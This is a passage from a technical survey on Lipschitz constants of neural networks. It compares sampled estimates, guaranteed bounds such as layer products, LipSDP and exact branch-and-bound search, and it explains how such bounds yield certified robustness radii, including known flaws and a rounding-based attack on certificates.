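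To test this, they put a masking step in front of a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, either a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour or JPEG compression. With random rival classes, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG, so masking no longer raised the score. They also proposed a version of CLEVER for smooth networks that samples the norm of the second derivatives, and its average scores were similar to the original's.

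The reply answers the staircase well, but only for masking that the user knows about and can bypass. It offers no way to detect saturated units inside a network, and it does not address the point that an estimate from samples guarantees nothing. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) starts from this gap. It treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a way to measure it, much as validation accuracy is used to reveal overfitting, so that evaluators need not design a new attack for every suspect network.

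Gradient masking also occurs in models that assess people, even with no adversary involved. If a credit model sorts ages into five-year brackets, its derivative with respect to age is zero except at the bracket edges, yet its output may jump on an applicant's thirty-fifth birthday. An auditor can detect this by comparing outputs on both sides of each edge. A confident classifier's flat probabilities mask gradients in the same way, which is another reason to differentiate scores instead of probabilities.

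### How many points are enough

Results on sample size confirm that the number of inputs, or dimension, is the main obstacle. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) studies the pairwise estimate for smooth functions with $d$ inputs and $n$ uniformly drawn points. In the worst case the probability of missing the constant by more than a tolerance $\delta$ is at most

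$$3\exp\left(-n\,\kappa\,\delta^{\,2d-1}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the dimension. To halve the tolerance at the same level of confidence, this formula requires $2^{2d-1}$ times as many points. That is 8 times as many with two inputs and 524,288 times as many with ten.

A better algorithm cannot remove the obstacle entirely. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) derives lower bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate the constant, for both exact and noisy observations. It also proposes a least-squares estimator that is faster than earlier consistent methods. A consistent estimator approaches the true constant as the sample grows without limit, but consistency alone does not determine how close the estimate is after 3,000 points.

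Newer estimators are designed to use samples more efficiently. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) samples some parts of the region more densely than others. Sampling more densely where large values have already been found helps when the slope increases gradually towards its peak. It helps much less in the small network, where the gradient norm is 1 right up to the kink, so samples before the kink give no information about the gradient beyond it.

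*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that a sample cannot yield an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless it covers every input, because the constant is a supremum over the whole input space. A sample can yield a lower confidence bound, a number that falls below the constant with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ increases this number, so it exceeds the constant more often. Someone who needs a cautious estimate can therefore raise $\alpha$, but the result is still not a certified bound.

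### How far off sampled estimates are in practice

The table includes reference values for small networks. Those for the two-input networks come from dense searches and are themselves lower bounds, while those of Jordan and Dimakis are exact.

| Network | Sampled estimate as a share of the reference |
|---|---|
| Two inputs, three classes (Khromov and Singh) | 94% (135.8 of 144.2) |
| Two inputs, 4 layers (Scaman and Virmaux) | 66% (4.36 of 6.56) |
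| Two inputs, 10 layers (Scaman and Virmaux) | 59% (10.04 of 17.1) |
| Ten inputs, synthetic data (Jordan and Dimakis) | 67% |
| 784 inputs, MNIST ones and sevens (Jordan and Dimakis) | 58% |

If an estimate is 58% of the true constant, any safe distance derived from it is too large by a factor of 1.7. That error is serious if the distance is meant as a guarantee, but tolerable in a rough description. Scaman and Virmaux's estimate fell well short of the constant even with 15,000 data points for only two inputs, so a large sample alone does not prevent underestimation.

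No one has exact values for large networks, only lower and upper bounds. Khromov and Singh compared a lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm in the data, with the simplest upper bound, the product of the layers' norms. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. The gap is much smaller in shallow networks and widens with training. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 units, the bounds start close together, but the gap between them widens during training as both grow more than sixtyfold.

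Khromov and Singh argue that the true value lies near the lower bound, at least for realistic inputs. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms, formed a million weighted averages of them, and found that the norms rose by less than a factor of two. In their two-input example, the steepest places lie along the boundary between classes, close to the training data, which explains why sampling the data finds them. This is good evidence about mixtures of images but little evidence about inputs that an adversary constructs, because the averages are just another sample. Nor does showing that the upper bound is loose establish that the lower bound is tight.

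Sampled estimates are more defensible for comparing models. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) varied the size of image classifiers and found that the sampled estimate and an upper bound rise and fall together, peaking near the size at which a network can just fit its training data. Cole and Williamson consider their pairwise estimate adequate for ranking models, though they acknowledge that it is biased downwards. Such a ranking is reliable only if the estimates fall short by similar proportions. If the sample misses a narrow steep region in model A but includes points from a broad one in model B, A will look smoother even when it is far steeper.

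### What a sample does support

One input is enough to refute a claimed upper bound on a Lipschitz constant. If a vendor states that a credit model's Lipschitz constant is at most 2, a single applicant with a gradient norm of 3.16 proves the vendor wrong, no matter how the auditor found that applicant.

A random sample can also put an upper limit on the share of the population with Jacobian norms above the largest one sampled. Suppose an auditor draws $n$ people independently from the population and the largest norm among them is $M$. If more than a share $p$ of the population had norms above $M$, all $n$ draws would have had to miss them, which has probability at most $(1-p)^n$. With 3,000 people, the auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the population has a norm above $M$. With 100 people, the figure is 3%. In the small network, a sample of 100 that missed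 the steep region would give $M = 1$. The auditor would be correct to state that at most 3% of people have a larger norm, since the true share is 2.3%, but wrong to report 1 as the Lipschitz constant.

This claim concerns the derivative at each person's own record, not what happens when the record changes. Someone at $(1, 1.9)$ counts among the people with a norm of 1, although a small increase in $x_2$ would take them into the steep region. The claim also requires random draws, because points from a gradient search or an attack do not represent the population, even though they can raise the lower bound.

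The draws must also be independent of training. Because a network is fitted to its training records, its derivatives may be unusually small there, especially if training penalized large derivatives at those points. An auditor should therefore sample records that were not used to fit the model or to choose between versions of it.

Finally, the share describes the whole population, and a small group can make up most of the exceptions. If 60 of the 3,000 applicants belong to a minority, the sample supports a limit of 0.1% for all applicants but only about 5% for that minority. To reach 0.1% for the minority, the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 of its members.

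## Computing a bound that is guaranteed to hold

A guaranteed bound has to come from the network's weights, because the function may be steeper at points that a finite set of evaluations misses. The fastest method takes a fraction of a second but can overestimate the Lipschitz constant by many orders of magnitude. The slowest finds the exact constant, but so far only for networks with a few dozen hidden units. An auditor can run several methods and report the smallest valid upper bound.

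### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The simplest bound multiplies the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, and a layer of ReLU units has constant 1, so

$$L \le \|W_L\|_2 \, \|W_{L-1}\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2 .$$

Power iteration finds each norm quickly, so this bound can be computed for feedforward networks of practically any size. For a residual block, which computes $x + \phi(x)$ from its input $x$, Luo and colleagues give the factor $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(\phi)$.

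In the small network $f(x_1,x_2) = |x_1| + 3\max(0, x_2-2)$, the first layer has norm $\sqrt 2$ and the second has norm $\sqrt{11}$. Their product is $\sqrt{22} = 4.69$, but the true constant is 3.16. The product would be exact only if one step could get the full stretch from both layers, and here the layers stretch different directions the most. The first layer stretches a step along $x_1$ the most, turning it into a change along $(1,-1,0)$ at the three hidden units. The second layer responds most to changes along $(1,1,3)$, which is at right angles to $(1,-1,0)$.

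This loss recurs at every layer boundary. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that in very wide networks, if the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers are independent and random, the product is too large by a factor of about $\pi$ per boundary, or roughly $10^{24}$ for 50 layers. Trained layers are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Their method SeqLip uses the actual alignment between layers to reduce the product, but for larger networks it relies on a greedy search that can return a value below the true constant.

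The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the third hidden unit's incoming weight and bias by $\sqrt 2$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $\sqrt 2$ leaves every score unchanged, because $\max(0, az) = a\max(0,z)$ for positive $a$. But the product falls from 4.69 to $\sqrt{13} = 3.61$. Two models' layer products may therefore differ only because their weights are scaled differently.

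Stopping power iteration early can invalidate the guarantee, because the method approaches a norm from below and the resulting product can be too small. The inequality $\|W\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|W\|_1 \|W\|_\infty}$ avoids this risk and needs only absolute row and column sums. Using the norm of the kernel weights for a convolutional layer can also invalidate the guarantee, which requires the norm of the whole linear map from input image to output image.

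The layer product does not include the biases, so restricting the inputs to a smaller region does not lower it. In the small network, the bias of $-2$ keeps the third unit off wherever $x_2$ is below 2. The local constant there is 1, but the layer product is still 4.69.

### Tracking which units can switch

Bound propagation uses the biases to determine which ReLU units can switch within a region. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, describe a version for boxes, regions that give each feature its own range:

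1. Push the ranges forward through the network, computing the smallest and largest value that each unit's input could take.
2. Assign each unit a range of slopes. For a ReLU unit, this is 1 if its input is always positive, 0 if it is always negative, and $[0,1]$ if it could be either.
3. Multiply the weight matrices and slope ranges together, starting from the output layer, using interval arithmetic. The result gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian.
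4. Replace each range with its largest absolute value and take the norm of the resulting matrix.

On the box where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the small network's first unit is always on and the other two are always off, so the Jacobian is $(1,0)$ throughout and the bound is exactly 1. If the box instead runs from $-1$ to 1 in $x_1$ and from 1 to 3 in $x_2$, all three units can switch. The Jacobian's entries have the ranges $[-1,1]$ and $[0,3]$, which give a bound of $\sqrt{10}$, again the exact value.

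Interval arithmetic is usually less accurate because it treats the units as independent. For example, the identity function $x = \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ has slope 1 everywhere, and exactly one of its two units is on at any nonzero input. On a box that contains zero, each unit contributes a slope in $[0,1]$, so the method returns $[0,2]$, a bound of 2. Cutting the box at zero removes the error because each unit then stays on or off throughout each side. In deep networks these errors compound, and with each layer more units could be either on or off according to the computed intervals.

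Fast-Lip, a 2018 method by Weng and others, applies the same idea to one score at a time. With one hidden layer, the derivative with respect to feature $k$ lies between $C_k + L_k$ and $C_k + U_k$, where $C_k$ is the sum of the weight products through units that are always on, and $L_k$ and $U_k$ are the sums of the negative and positive products through undecided units. The largest absolute value in each feature's range forms a vector whose dual norm is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Gründler and colleagues also describe RecurJac, which recursively tightens the range of each Jacobian entry, and a generalization by Shi and colleagues (2022), which propagates bounds through the chain rule's backward computation.

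*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) scaled guaranteed local bounds up to AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers. The method computes a local Lipschitz constant for each layer, leaving out units that must stay at zero, and multiplies these constants together. The resulting lower bounds on the smallest adversarial change are orders of magnitude larger than those from multiplying the layers' global constants.

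However, their local constant compares each input only with one fixed input $x_0$. For a ReLU unit whose input is $-1$ at $x_0$ and can rise to 1, the constant is $1/2$, since the output rises by 1 while the input rises by 2. The constant bounds how far one applicant's score can move, but not the difference between the scores of two other applicants in the same region, where the slope can be 1.

An auditor can also check whether a ReLU network with few input features is linear on a box. Inputs that switch on the same set of units form a convex region, so if all corners of the box switch on the same units, the network is linear throughout the box, as Gründler and colleagues point out. One Jacobian then gives the exact local constant. A box has $2^d$ corners, so the check takes 1,024 evaluations with ten features but about a billion with thirty.

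### Semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds the Lipschitz constant for all inputs at once without listing the network's linear pieces. It relies on the fact that when the input of a ReLU unit changes by $z$, its output changes by an amount $p$ between 0 and $z$, so $p(z-p) \ge 0$.

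For the small network, this fact is enough to prove the exact constant by hand. Let two inputs differ by $(a,b)$. The inputs of the three hidden units then change by $z = (a, -a, b)$, their outputs change by some $p_1, p_2, p_3$, and the score changes by $s = p_1 + p_2 + 3p_3$. Expanding both sides confirms that

$$10(a^2+b^2) - s^2 = 20\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i(z_i - p_i) + 10(a-p_1+p_2)^2 + 10(b-p_3)^2 + (3p_1+3p_2-p_3)^2 .$$

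No term on the right can be negative, so $s^2 \le 10(a^2+b^2)$. The score therefore changes by at most $\sqrt{10}$ times the distance.

LipSDP searches for such a proof automatically. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, it looks for the smallest $\rho$ and a diagonal matrix $T$ of nonnegative weights, one per hidden unit, such that

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W_1^\top T \\ T W_1 & -2T + W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

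The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. When this condition holds, $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The proof above corresponds to $\rho = 10$ and weights of 10. Minimizing $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle. Because of rounding, the solvers satisfy the condition only approximately, so a careful user will raise $\rho$ slightly and check the eigenvalues again.

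The bound is not always exact, because $p(z-p) \ge 0$ leaves out much of what is known about a ReLU unit, including its bias. LipSDP also measures distance in the Euclidean norm. Converting the bound to apply to input changes measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm multiplies it by up to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

The matrix has a row and a column for every input and hidden unit, so the program is slow to solve for a deep network. But each unit's inequality involves only neighbouring layers, so most of the matrix is zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this sparsity to split the large condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. The speedup is largest for deep networks.

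ECLipsE, a 2024 method by Xu and Sivaranjani, eliminates one layer at a time and solves a small problem for each. Its fast version replaces the solver with a formula, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) continues this line of work. Formulas can replace the solver because any weights that satisfy the matrix condition give a valid bound, even if they are not the best ones. In the small network, setting all three weights to $\rho/\|W_1\|_2^2$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$, between the true value of 3.16 and the layer product of 4.69.

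Other work adapts the approach to different units and to local regions. GroupSort units sort their inputs within small groups. An output can therefore change even when the input in the same position does not, so the inequality for single units fails. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) addresses these units.

In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) bound how much a network's output can change within a ball around one input. They also solve the dual program, a companion problem whose solution can show that the bound is exact and identify the input that changes the output most. For networks with hundreds of units, they first build a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the chosen input. Their "local Lipschitz constant" is the largest output change in the ball, not the change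 per unit of distance, so readers cannot compare it directly with the other figures here.

### Searching the linear pieces

Exact methods find the linear piece with the largest Jacobian norm, and save time by ruling out most pieces without examining them. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, expresses the task as a mixed-integer program, which maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints while some variables must be 0 or 1. Each undecided ReLU unit gets a variable $a$ that is 1 when the unit is on. Both the network's output and its gradient then require only weighted sums and products of the form $y = a x$. If $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, four linear inequalities express such a product:

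$$l a \le y \le u a, \qquad x - u(1-a) \le y \le x - l(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = x$, and $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. Bound propagation supplies $l$ and $u$, which requires the region to be bounded. LipMIP computes exact constants for ReLU networks that output one score when input distance is measured in the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. LipLP, a faster variant that lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, also gives a valid upper bound.

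LipBaB, by Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), handles all $\ell_p$ norms, including the Euclidean norm, and can search all inputs. ExLipBaB, by Splittgerber, extends it from ReLU networks to any continuous piecewise linear network, including those with GroupSort units. Both use branch and bound:

1. Compute an upper bound for the whole region by bound propagation, and set a starting lower bound. LipBaB starts from zero, and ExLipBaB starts from the largest Jacobian norm at a few random points.
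2. Take the subregion with the largest upper bound.
3. Choose an undecided unit in the earliest layer that has one, and cut the subregion where that unit switches. All earlier layers are linear there, so the cut is flat and the parts are again polytopes.
4. Update the undecided units and the upper bound for each part. If a part has no undecided units, its Jacobian is constant, so compute the exact norm and raise the lower bound if this norm is larger.
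5. Discard every part whose upper bound is no larger than the best lower bound.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the largest remaining upper bound equals the lower bound, or is close enough.

For the small network, the initial upper bound over all inputs is $\sqrt{10}$. Cutting at $x_1 = 0$ leaves that bound unchanged on both sides. On the side where $x_1$ is positive, a second cut at $x_2 = 2$ produces a part where the gradient is constant at $(1,3)$, with norm $\sqrt{10}$. The lower bound now equals the upper bound, so the search can stop without examining the pieces where $x_1$ is negative. But in the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of units.

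### Comparing the methods

As a check, Splittgerber recomputed the exact constants published in the LipBaB paper for four ReLU networks, and his values matched to more than ten decimal places. He then trained small networks to predict the age of abalone (a shellfish), the quality of wine and the number of bicycles rented. The table shows the global Euclidean constants of these small networks.

| Network (hidden units per layer) | Layer product | Bound propagation | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact |
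|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, ReLU (16, 16) | 14.27 | 15.22 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, GroupSort (16, 16) | 10.41 | 8.92 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 minutes |
| Wine, ReLU (12, 12) | 5.86 | 4.78 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine, GroupSort (12, 12) | 3.78 | 11.09 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2 seconds |
| Wine, GroupSort (24, 24) | 6.10 | 25.3 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 minutes |
| Bicycles, ReLU (20, 16, 8) | 30,848 | 20,846 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 11 hours |

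LipSDP is usually within about 10% of the exact value, but it is almost twice the exact value for the abalone network with GroupSort units. For the bicycle network, its value is below the exact constant, so it is not an upper bound. Bound propagation gives loose bounds here because the region is all inputs, where few units are decided, and in three of the six rows it is worse than the layer product. The running time of the exact search depends on more than network size. The search had not finished after 12 hours on a wine network with two layers of 24 ReLU units, or after 24 hours on a bicycle network with GroupSort units.

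The larger GroupSort wine network also shows how far sampling can underestimate the exact constant. Splittgerber evaluated its Jacobian at 5 million grid points, and the largest norm was 1.63, or 39% of the exact 4.23. With eleven features, a grid of that size has only about four values per feature. For the smaller ReLU wine network, the largest norm on a grid of the same size was 1.68, or 96% of the exact constant. Someone who had only the two sampled values could not tell which was close to its exact constant.

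Restricting the region makes the exact search much faster. For the same GroupSort network, limiting every feature to $[-0.1, 0.1]$ cuts the time from about 6 minutes to 5 seconds and lowers the constant from 4.23 to 3.32. With limits of 0.2 and 0.4, the constants are 3.61 and 4.12, and the times are 40 and 136 seconds. At a limit of 1, the constant already equals the global one. Even the smallest of these boxes contains a point where the network is twice as steep as at any point on the grid.

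Jordan and Dimakis compared upper bounds over small or bounded regions for two networks. The first separates ones from sevens in MNIST and has three hidden layers of 20 units. For this network, they let each pixel change by up to 0.1. The second has ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units. They trained it on synthetic data and searched the whole unit cube. The table shows how far each method's bound exceeds the exact constant.

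| Method | MNIST: excess | MNIST: seconds | Synthetic: excess | Synthetic: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 0% | 69 | 0% | 39 |
| LipLP | 39% | 0.23 | 362% | 0.03 |
| Fast-Lip | 63% | 0.002 | 388% | 0.001 |
| LipSDP | 114% | 21 | 39% | 2.7 |
| SeqLip (no guarantee) | 120% | 0.02 | 99% | 0.02 |
| Layer product | 213% | under 0.001 | 997% | under 0.001 |

Fast-Lip and LipLP do well in the small MNIST region because many units cannot switch there. LipSDP does far better than they do on the synthetic network, where the region is the much larger unit cube. The comparison puts LipSDP at a disadvantage, since it bounds the global Euclidean constant while the exact values are local and use a different norm. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the estimates' errors grow as a network trains, so a method's accuracy on an untrained network is poor evidence of its accuracy on the trained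 one.

### A published upper bound that was too low

One variant of LipSDP returned 1.30 for the smaller ReLU wine network, whose exact Lipschitz constant is 1.74. The grid search had already found a gradient norm of 1.68 in under three seconds, which is enough to show that 1.30 is not an upper bound. The same variant, which Fazlyab and colleagues had presented as their most accurate, also produced the 5,895 for the bicycle network.

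The likely cause is an error in the theory behind this variant. In addition to the inequality for each unit, it uses one for every pair of units $i$ and $j$:

$$(p_i - p_j)\big((z_i - z_j) - (p_i - p_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

Fazlyab and colleagues justified this by noting that all units apply the same function. The inequality holds if $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the *values* of two units' inputs for a single network input, because the two units are then two points on one curve. But a bound on the Lipschitz constant requires the inequality to hold for *changes* in those values between two network inputs, and it can fail for such changes.

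Pauli, Koch and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). Suppose one ReLU unit's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1 but the outputs by 0 and 1, so the left side of the inequality is $(-1)(0.5 + 1) = -1.5$.

Pauli and colleagues also constructed a network for which the faulty variant certifies any positive number, however small:

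$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5 .$$

This function resembles a cosine near zero, and its steepest slope is close to 1. Its two units have the same input weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount and $z_1 - z_2 = 0$. The false inequality then forces $p_1 - p_2 = 0$. Since the output depends only on the difference between the two units, the program returns a bound of 0 on the slope.

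The corrected method drops the pairwise weights and keeps $T$ diagonal, as in the matrix condition above. It gives 1.84 for the wine network, which is above the exact constant, as an upper bound should be. The survey by Luo and colleagues gives only the diagonal version.

The flaw also affects results that look right. Splittgerber used the faulty variant for ReLU networks unless he noted otherwise, so the bound of 11.22 for the abalone network is apparently not guaranteed, even though it is just above the exact value of 11.21. Fazlyab and colleagues had observed that the variant's bounds almost coincided with a simple lower bound, which seemed at the time to show that the variant's bounds were tight. Readers of a LipSDP figure should check which variant produced it and compare the figure with the largest gradient norm in a sample. This comparison can show that a bound is too low, but it cannot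 prove that a bound is correct.

### Attention and transformers

Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token (a vector that represents a piece of the input) with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights come from a softmax over the dot products of pairs of tokens.

Three tokens with one feature each are enough to show the problem. Let their values be $x$, $s$ and $-s$, and set all the weights of the attention layer to 1. The output for the first token is

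$$g(x) = \frac{x e^{x^2} + s e^{s x} - s e^{-s x}}{e^{x^2} + e^{s x} + e^{-s x}}, \qquad g'(0) = \frac{1 + 2s^2}{3} .$$

For $s = 1$ the slope at zero is 1, for $s = 10$ it is 67, and for $s = 100$ it is 6,667. Moving $x$ slightly shifts weight from one of the other tokens to the other. A greater distance between those two tokens increases both the amount of weight that shifts and how far the average moves for a given shift. Every slope is finite, but no single bound holds for all of them, which proves that there is no global constant. Luo and colleagues infer this from known upper bounds that grow with the input, but that is not a proof, since the bounds might be loose.

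For $n$ tokens and inputs of norm at most $\delta$, where the constant is finite, Luo and colleagues report this bound by Castin and colleagues (2024):

$$\sqrt 3\,\|W_V\|_2\,\Big(\|A\|_2^2\,\delta^4(4n+1) + n\Big)^{1/2} .$$

Here $W_V$ holds the value weights, which transform the tokens before averaging, and $A$ combines the query and key weights, which determine the scores. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens, while an earlier bound by Hu and colleagues (2024) grows with the square of that number. For 1,000 tokens, inputs of norm at most 1, and matrices of norm 1, the newer bound is about 122 and the older one about 2 million.

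Yudin and colleagues (2025) refined the analysis by using the actual attention weights. With $P$ as the matrix of these weights, their bound for one attention head is

$$\|W_V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2 + 2\|x\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i \big\|\mathrm{diag}(P_i) - P_i^{\vphantom{\top}} P_i^\top\big\|_2\Big),$$

where $P_i$ contains the weights that token $i$ gives to all tokens. The last norm is that of the softmax Jacobian. It is at most $1/2$, and it approaches zero when a token puts nearly all its weight on one other token. The bound can then be far smaller than one that assumes the worst weights. However, $P$ depends on the input, so the formula limits the Jacobian at one input only. To certify a region, one must find the largest value of the expression over that region, and the attention weights may be much less concentrated elsewhere in it.

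These results cover a single attention layer, but a transformer stacks many. If each layer adds its attention output to its input and the attention has a bound of 122, the layer has a bound of $1 + 122 = 123$. Over twelve layers, the product is about $10^{25}$, before counting the other parts of the network. Multiplying such bounds across a whole language model would give a valid certificate, but one too loose to be useful.

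## Turning a bound into a robustness guarantee

Dividing a classifier's margin by an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first such guarantee for individual inputs. Most of the difficulty is in finding an upper bound that is not much larger than the true constant.

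### Deriving the radius

Let $c$ be the predicted class at an input $x$, let $j$ be a rival class, and let $g_j = f_c - f_j$ be the margin between them. Suppose $L_j$ is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant of $g_j$ over the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. Then for every change $h$ of length at most $R$,

$$g_j(x+h) \;\ge\; g_j(x) - L_j\,\|h\| .$$

The right side stays positive as long as $\|h\|$ is less than $g_j(x)/L_j$, so rival $j$ cannot overtake class $c$ within that distance. The same must hold for every rival, and the argument applies only inside the ball where $L_j$ is valid. The certified radius is therefore

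$$r = \min\Big(R,\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}\Big).$$

A rival that scores below the runner-up can determine the radius. If the runner-up trails by 3 with a constant of 3, it allows a radius of 1, but a rival that trails by 4 with a constant of 8 allows only 0.5.

Hein and Andriushchenko choose the $R$ that makes $r$ largest. A larger ball raises the cap on the radius but often increases the constant too. They show that for a linear classifier $r$ is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Their proof assumes a smooth network, but the generalized Jacobian extends it to ReLU networks.

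Suppose a lender uses the small network $f(x_1,x_2) = |x_1| + 3\max(0, x_2-2)$ and approves applicants whose score reaches 4. An applicant at $(1, 1.9)$ has a score of 1, so the lender rejects them by a margin of $4 - 1 = 3$. The nearest point where the decision changes is about $(1.33, 2.89)$, at a distance of 1.04.

| Constant used for the applicant at $(1, 1.9)$ | Value | Claimed radius | Is the claim true? |
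|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the applicant's record | 1 | 3 | No |
| Exact global constant | 3.16 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Layer product | 4.69 | 0.64 | Yes |

The exact constant certifies slightly less than the true distance to the boundary because using the constant means applying the steepest slope along the whole path. The shortest path starts below $x_2 = 2$, where the score rises more slowly.

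Leaving out the cap $R$ leads to the same false claim as using the gradient at the point. In a ball of radius 0.1 around $(1, 1.9)$, the third unit never switches on, so the local constant is 1 and the margin divided by it is 3, but the valid radius is only 0.1. The local calculation is much more useful for an applicant at $(1, 0)$, who has the same margin. A ball of radius 2 stays in the flat region, so the local constant certifies a radius of 2, while the global constant still certifies 0.95. The true distance to the decision boundary is 2.85.

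### The weaker version for a whole score vector

Many methods bound the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the whole list of scores instead of the margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that in Euclidean distance this gives the radius

$$r = \frac{f_c(x) - \max_{j\neq c} f_j(x)}{\sqrt 2\, L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt 2$ is needed because the top score can fall while a rival's score rises, so the margin can change up to $\sqrt 2$ times as fast as the score vector. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the factor for other $\ell_p$ norms as $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, which is 2 for $\ell_\infty$ and 1 for $\ell_1$.

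This version can give a smaller radius, depending on how the network expresses its scores. If the lender's model gives "refuse" a constant score of 4 and "approve" the score $f$, then $L = 3.16$ and the radius for the applicant at $(1, 1.9)$ falls from 0.95 to 0.67. If "refuse" instead scores $2 - f/2$ and "approve" scores $f/2 - 2$, the margin is the same, so the model makes the same decision for every applicant, but $L$ is 2.24 and the radius is 0.95 again.

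Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version without the $\sqrt 2$. It multiplies a bound for the layers before the last by $\|w_c - w_j\|_2$, the norm of the difference between the two classes' output weights. This takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to use the weaker formula when the last layer's weights are available.

### What each kind of error costs

A constant that is too small makes the guarantee false. If the lender relied on the gradient at $(1, 1.9)$, it would conclude that no change of less than 3 can alter the decision, although a change of 1.04 does. A constant estimated by sampling is also too small whenever the sample misses the steepest region.

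If the constant is too large, the guarantee is still true but less useful. With the layer product, a lender who requires a radius of 0.9 must send this applicant to a human reviewer, even though the decision is stable to that distance. For ordinary deep networks, the guarantee can become useless. Tsuzuku and colleagues reported a median certified radius of 0.012 for a small image classifier with ordinary training, while the adversarial examples they found had a median distance of 0.97.

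Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. The theory describes exact arithmetic, but rounding makes a deployed network's output move in small jumps. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates from a certifier that had passed formal verification. For normally trained networks, they occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and a search at the usual radii found none.

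Someone who controls the weights can make the problem serious. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier did not detect the change, but the large intermediate values made the rounding errors much larger. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly. Of the 9,549 images certified at a radius of 0.3, at least 24 had a differently classified image within that distance. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network made at least 7.9% of its certificates false. Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately and require the margin to exceed the two bounds combined.

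Programming errors can also invalidate a robustness guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

### Networks with a constant of at most 1

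Designers can build a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 instead of measuring the constant after training. If each layer's constant is at most 1, so is their product, which bounds the constant of the whole network. The certified radius then follows from the scores the network already computes.

This constraint need not restrict where the decision boundary lies. For two classes, the signed distance to the boundary (positive on one side, negative on the other) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whatever the boundary's shape. Brau and colleagues point out that a network computing this function would certify each input's exact distance to the boundary. It is difficult to find layers and training methods that closely approximate the function.

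Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm satisfies the constraint, but the resulting network may be much less sensitive to its input than the bound allows, because neighbouring layers may stretch different directions the most. An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies $W^\top W = I$, preserves the length of every vector and so stretches no direction more than another. For linear layers of this kind, the spectral norm of the product therefore equals the product of the spectral norms.

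Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build such matrices from a freely trainable matrix $V$ with the formula

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

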